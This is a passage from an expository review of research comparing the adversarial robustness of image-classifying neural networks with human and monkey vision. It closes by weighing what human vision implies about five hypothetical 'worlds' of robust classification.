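Attacks designed for ordinary networks have only small effects on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make those effects as large as possible. They computed each attack on ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another classifier. They also put a filter in front of each network to blur the edges of the picture, as the eye does. The ℓ∞ budget was 32 steps out of 255, eight times the usual for ImageNet.

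The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. In one condition, the attack pushed the picture towards the wrong class. In a control condition, the researchers turned the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it, so the picture was just as noisy but the changes no longer lined up with the object. People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the controls.

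In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane, altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's class more than half the time, so the attack had done more than make the image harder to recognise.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported a 4 to 9 percentage point increase in errors in an experiment of the same design. When 50 other people had unlimited time to look at the cats and dogs, they misidentified 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. A budget of 32 steps can hide important details, which may explain some of this difference.

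Veerabadran and colleagues then tested budgets of 2 to 16 steps, which include those in common use. In their clearest experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side, with no time limit. For example, one version of an omelette picture was altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. When asked which looked more like a cat, people picked the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, at 52% for a budget of two steps and about 56% on average over all the budgets. A network that the attack had not been designed for picked the version altered towards the requested class 85.3% of the time at two steps.

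This result shows that human vision picks up some of the faint patterns that networks use, but it does not show that people have low robust accuracy. The participants were choosing between two versions of an omelette picture, and in a separate test they made few errors when naming single pictures altered by up to 16 steps. People seem to give these faint patterns very little weight when the object is clear.

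Other experiments have tested whether people can tell how a network will label an adversarial image. Zhou and Firestone found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people could do this reliably for a wide range of images, including patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that agreement between people and networks was weak and came largely from educated guesses based on features such as colour. It fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Neither result measures robustness, because a person may be able to guess a network's answer without believing it.

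### Images computed from robust networks

People are much easier to fool with images made by attacking a robust network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked four versions of a 50-layer network, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially with different perturbation budgets. They showed the altered photographs to 119 people online for 200 milliseconds each, without a masking pattern. Participants then chose among nine classes, such as dog, bird and crab, with no time limit.

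The largest ℓ2 budget in the main comparison was 30. Random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising objects, and changes designed for the ordinary network hardly affected them. But when the changes came from a network trained adversarially with a budget of 3, about 90% of the participants' answers no longer matched the original class. When the researchers chose the new class in advance, people gave that answer 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

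Much of the earlier evidence for human robustness therefore came from weak attacks, as it did for many early defences of networks.

However, this experiment's ℓ2 budget of 30 was large. The usual ImageNet budget allows each pixel value to change by at most four steps. Changing all 150,528 values in a photograph by that much gives an ℓ2 length of about 6. With a budget of 30, an attacker can change every value by about 20 steps, or make larger changes to one part of the picture.

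To compare people with a network under similar conditions, Gaziv and colleagues also showed the altered images to a second robust network, trained in the same way as the first but from a different random starting point. The attack was therefore not computed on either the people or this network. People made as many errors as the network only when the changes were about twice as large. By this measure, people are more robust than an adversarially trained network, but the gap is far smaller than the one between people and an ordinary network.

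### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded the activity of neurons at 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. During the recordings, the monkey looked at photographs for 100 milliseconds each.

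An attack needs a model of its target, so the researchers built a network to predict how each site would respond to a picture. Every day they computed attacks on the model, showed the altered pictures to the monkey, and retrained the model on the responses. They measured each site's sensitivity as

largest change in response found within the budget ÷ ordinary variation in response between pictures,

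averaged over many pictures. They calculated the same ratio for units near the output of three networks.

The recording sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those of two adversarially trained networks. The true difference from the adversarially trained networks may be larger, because the researchers could attack the networks with full knowledge of their parameters, whereas their model of the brain was imperfect and probably missed the most effective changes.

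An ℓ2 change of 1 to a picture is smaller than turning a single pixel from black to white. People asked whether two pictures were identical detected it only 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A change of about 2.5 could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred class as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred class. A change of 10 produced a stronger response than any natural class did, at 310 electrical pulses per second compared with 216.

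Guo and colleagues call this a paradox because primates seem to recognise objects robustly even though their neurons are so sensitive. They suggest that recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain may correct the errors of individual neurons by combining the responses of many. Each attack targeted one site, and a change that misleads one group of neurons may leave most of the others unaffected. A classifier whose individual units are sensitive can still be robust if an attacker cannot shift enough of them in the same direction at once.

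### Attacking a brain without its blueprint

An attacker who knows a network's parameters can search directly for image changes that fool it, but nobody can do this for a person. Experimenters have to find changes that fool a network and then test them on people, so they may miss changes that would work better on people.

The monkey experiment gives some idea of how much experiments on people may miss. At a budget of 1, the changes the researchers found had 2.7 times as much effect on the sixth day as on the second, because the model had learned from more recordings. The neurons had presumably changed little. A better model of human vision might likewise reveal small changes that fool people, but no experiment on people has had such a model.

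Viewing time complicates the comparison too. An ordinary image network processes a picture once, from input to output. A person with enough time can move their eyes and use the brain's feedback connections. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why their images fooled people only when shown briefly. Feedback may make human vision more robust, or people with plenty of time may be just as vulnerable to attacks that nobody can yet compute from networks without feedback. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

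It is still hard to decide when a person is wrong, because the label of a photograph is whatever people say it shows. Elsayed and colleagues could call an answer an error because people who looked for longer gave a different one. If everyone gave an altered picture a new label, however long they looked, there would be no obvious reason to say it still belonged to its original class.

### Changes that alter the true label

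The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that a change within the budget never alters what a picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this assumption can fail. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph using an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A budget of 30, as in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, is therefore large enough to add a new object, so some of their participants may have correctly named what the altered picture showed.

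No single budget can avoid this problem, because two changes of equal size can have very different effects on what a picture shows. A perfect measure of distance would place every picture closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. Tramèr and colleagues point out that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, since it would let anyone classify a picture by its nearest labelled neighbour.

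They tested the consequences on MNIST's handwritten digits. A program altered 100 digits within each budget to look like other digits, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled them. The table shows how often at least 70% of people agreed on a new label:

| ℓ∞ budget | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

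One network came with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of its answers on the MNIST test set would stay correct under any change of up to 0.4. The proof was valid, but it counted the original label as correct even when a change made people see a different digit. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

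Such a network can still do well on the benchmark because the dataset contains few of the pictures it would get wrong. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task in which one feature determines the true label. A second feature almost always agrees with the label in the cleaned-up dataset but hardly ever predicts it elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second feature has high standard and robust accuracy on the dataset, even at budgets large enough to reverse the true label. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is somewhat like the second feature, since it helps to identify an 8 in the dataset but doesn't help much to tell whether an arbitrary drawing is an 8.

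People gave new labels to about a fifth of the digits that the program had altered by no more than 0.3. This could not be predicted from the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because their closest MNIST training images with different labels were 0.737 apart.

### People and the pictures that fool a robust network

At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, attacks seem to change the true label of a small but not negligible share of pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that fooled their best network. On average, these people labelled about 64% correctly, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered versions. If they would also have recognised every attacked picture that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the level at which the researchers' scaling formula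 predicts that robust accuracy will stop rising.

The researchers then looked for pictures that no longer showed their original class. They combined the three people's answers with GPT-4's, and kept a picture if at least two of the four were right or if one person was right and confident. They called the other 727 pictures, about 7% of the test set, invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network, as if the attack had turned a horse into a deer. The rest were too unclear to identify.

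Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Invalid pictures in the benchmark therefore account for some of the gap between networks and perfect robust accuracy, but less than half, since people lead by about 17 points on both versions of the test.

These figures are rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and they misnamed more than a tenth of the unaltered pictures, so some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The attacks targeted the network, as in the GPT-4 test, and attacks aimed at people could only lower the human scores.

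The invalid pictures may also become more common as networks become more robust. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with changes that look like noise, but an attack on a robust one often has to alter the object itself. Measuring robust accuracy against the original labels will then increasingly count a network's answer as wrong when it matches the answer people give.

### Human vision and the five worlds

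Human vision is good evidence against a severe form of World 1. If photographs behaved like the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with a strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, a classifier as accurate as the best person on ImageNet (97.3%) could classify at most 51% of attacked pictures correctly. People almost certainly do better than that, because most objects remain easy to recognise at the usual perturbation sizes.

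The evidence does not exclude a milder conflict. If the strong feature were right 99% of the time, the same formula would not limit the robust accuracy of a classifier that is 97.3% accurate, but it would limit that of a 99.5% accurate one to about 50%. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 networks reach 99.5%, and no experiment has shown that people can match them while resisting attacks. The last few points of accuracy could depend on fragile details that human vision ignores. Telling dog breeds apart could plausibly depend on such details, although Shankar and colleagues expect that people would also improve with more practice.

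World 2, in which robust classifiers exist but take too long to run, fits human vision poorly, because the people in these experiments recognised most unaltered objects after seeing them for a fraction of a second. But a brain has far more connections than an image network has parameters, so human vision is compatible with Nakkiran's proposal that robust classifiers have to be more complex than accurate ones. Robust networks may still need to be much larger than today's.

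The argument is much weaker against World 3, in which learning a robust classifier takes too many examples. Adults have years of visual experience, and even one view per second for twelve hours a day comes to about 16 million views a year, over 300 times the number of CIFAR-10 training images. Most of these views are unlabelled and many are nearly identical, but they show objects moving, turning and passing behind one another. Evolution also shaped the visual system over an immense number of earlier lives. Nobody knows how many training images this experience and evolution are equivalent to.

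Human vision also does not rule out World 4, in which a robust classifier is hard to find. With photographs, people may be like the holder of the secret key in the cryptographic tasks, because the classes are human categories and evolution supplied much of the machinery for recognising them. Evolution and childhood learning did find a solution, but the search may have taken far more computation than any laboratory has available.

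World 5, in which researchers have not yet found the right algorithm, is compatible with everything known about human vision. Veerabadran and colleagues list several differences between people and image networks that might explain why people are more robust. People learn from richer data, use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, represent scenes in three dimensions and have feedback connections throughout the visual cortex. Other researchers have found that giving networks some of these properties makes them more robust. If richer data explains most of the human advantage, photographs are closer to World 3. If feedback or three-dimensional representation explains it, engineers may be able to build the same feature into networks without collecting as many images as a person sees in a lifetime.
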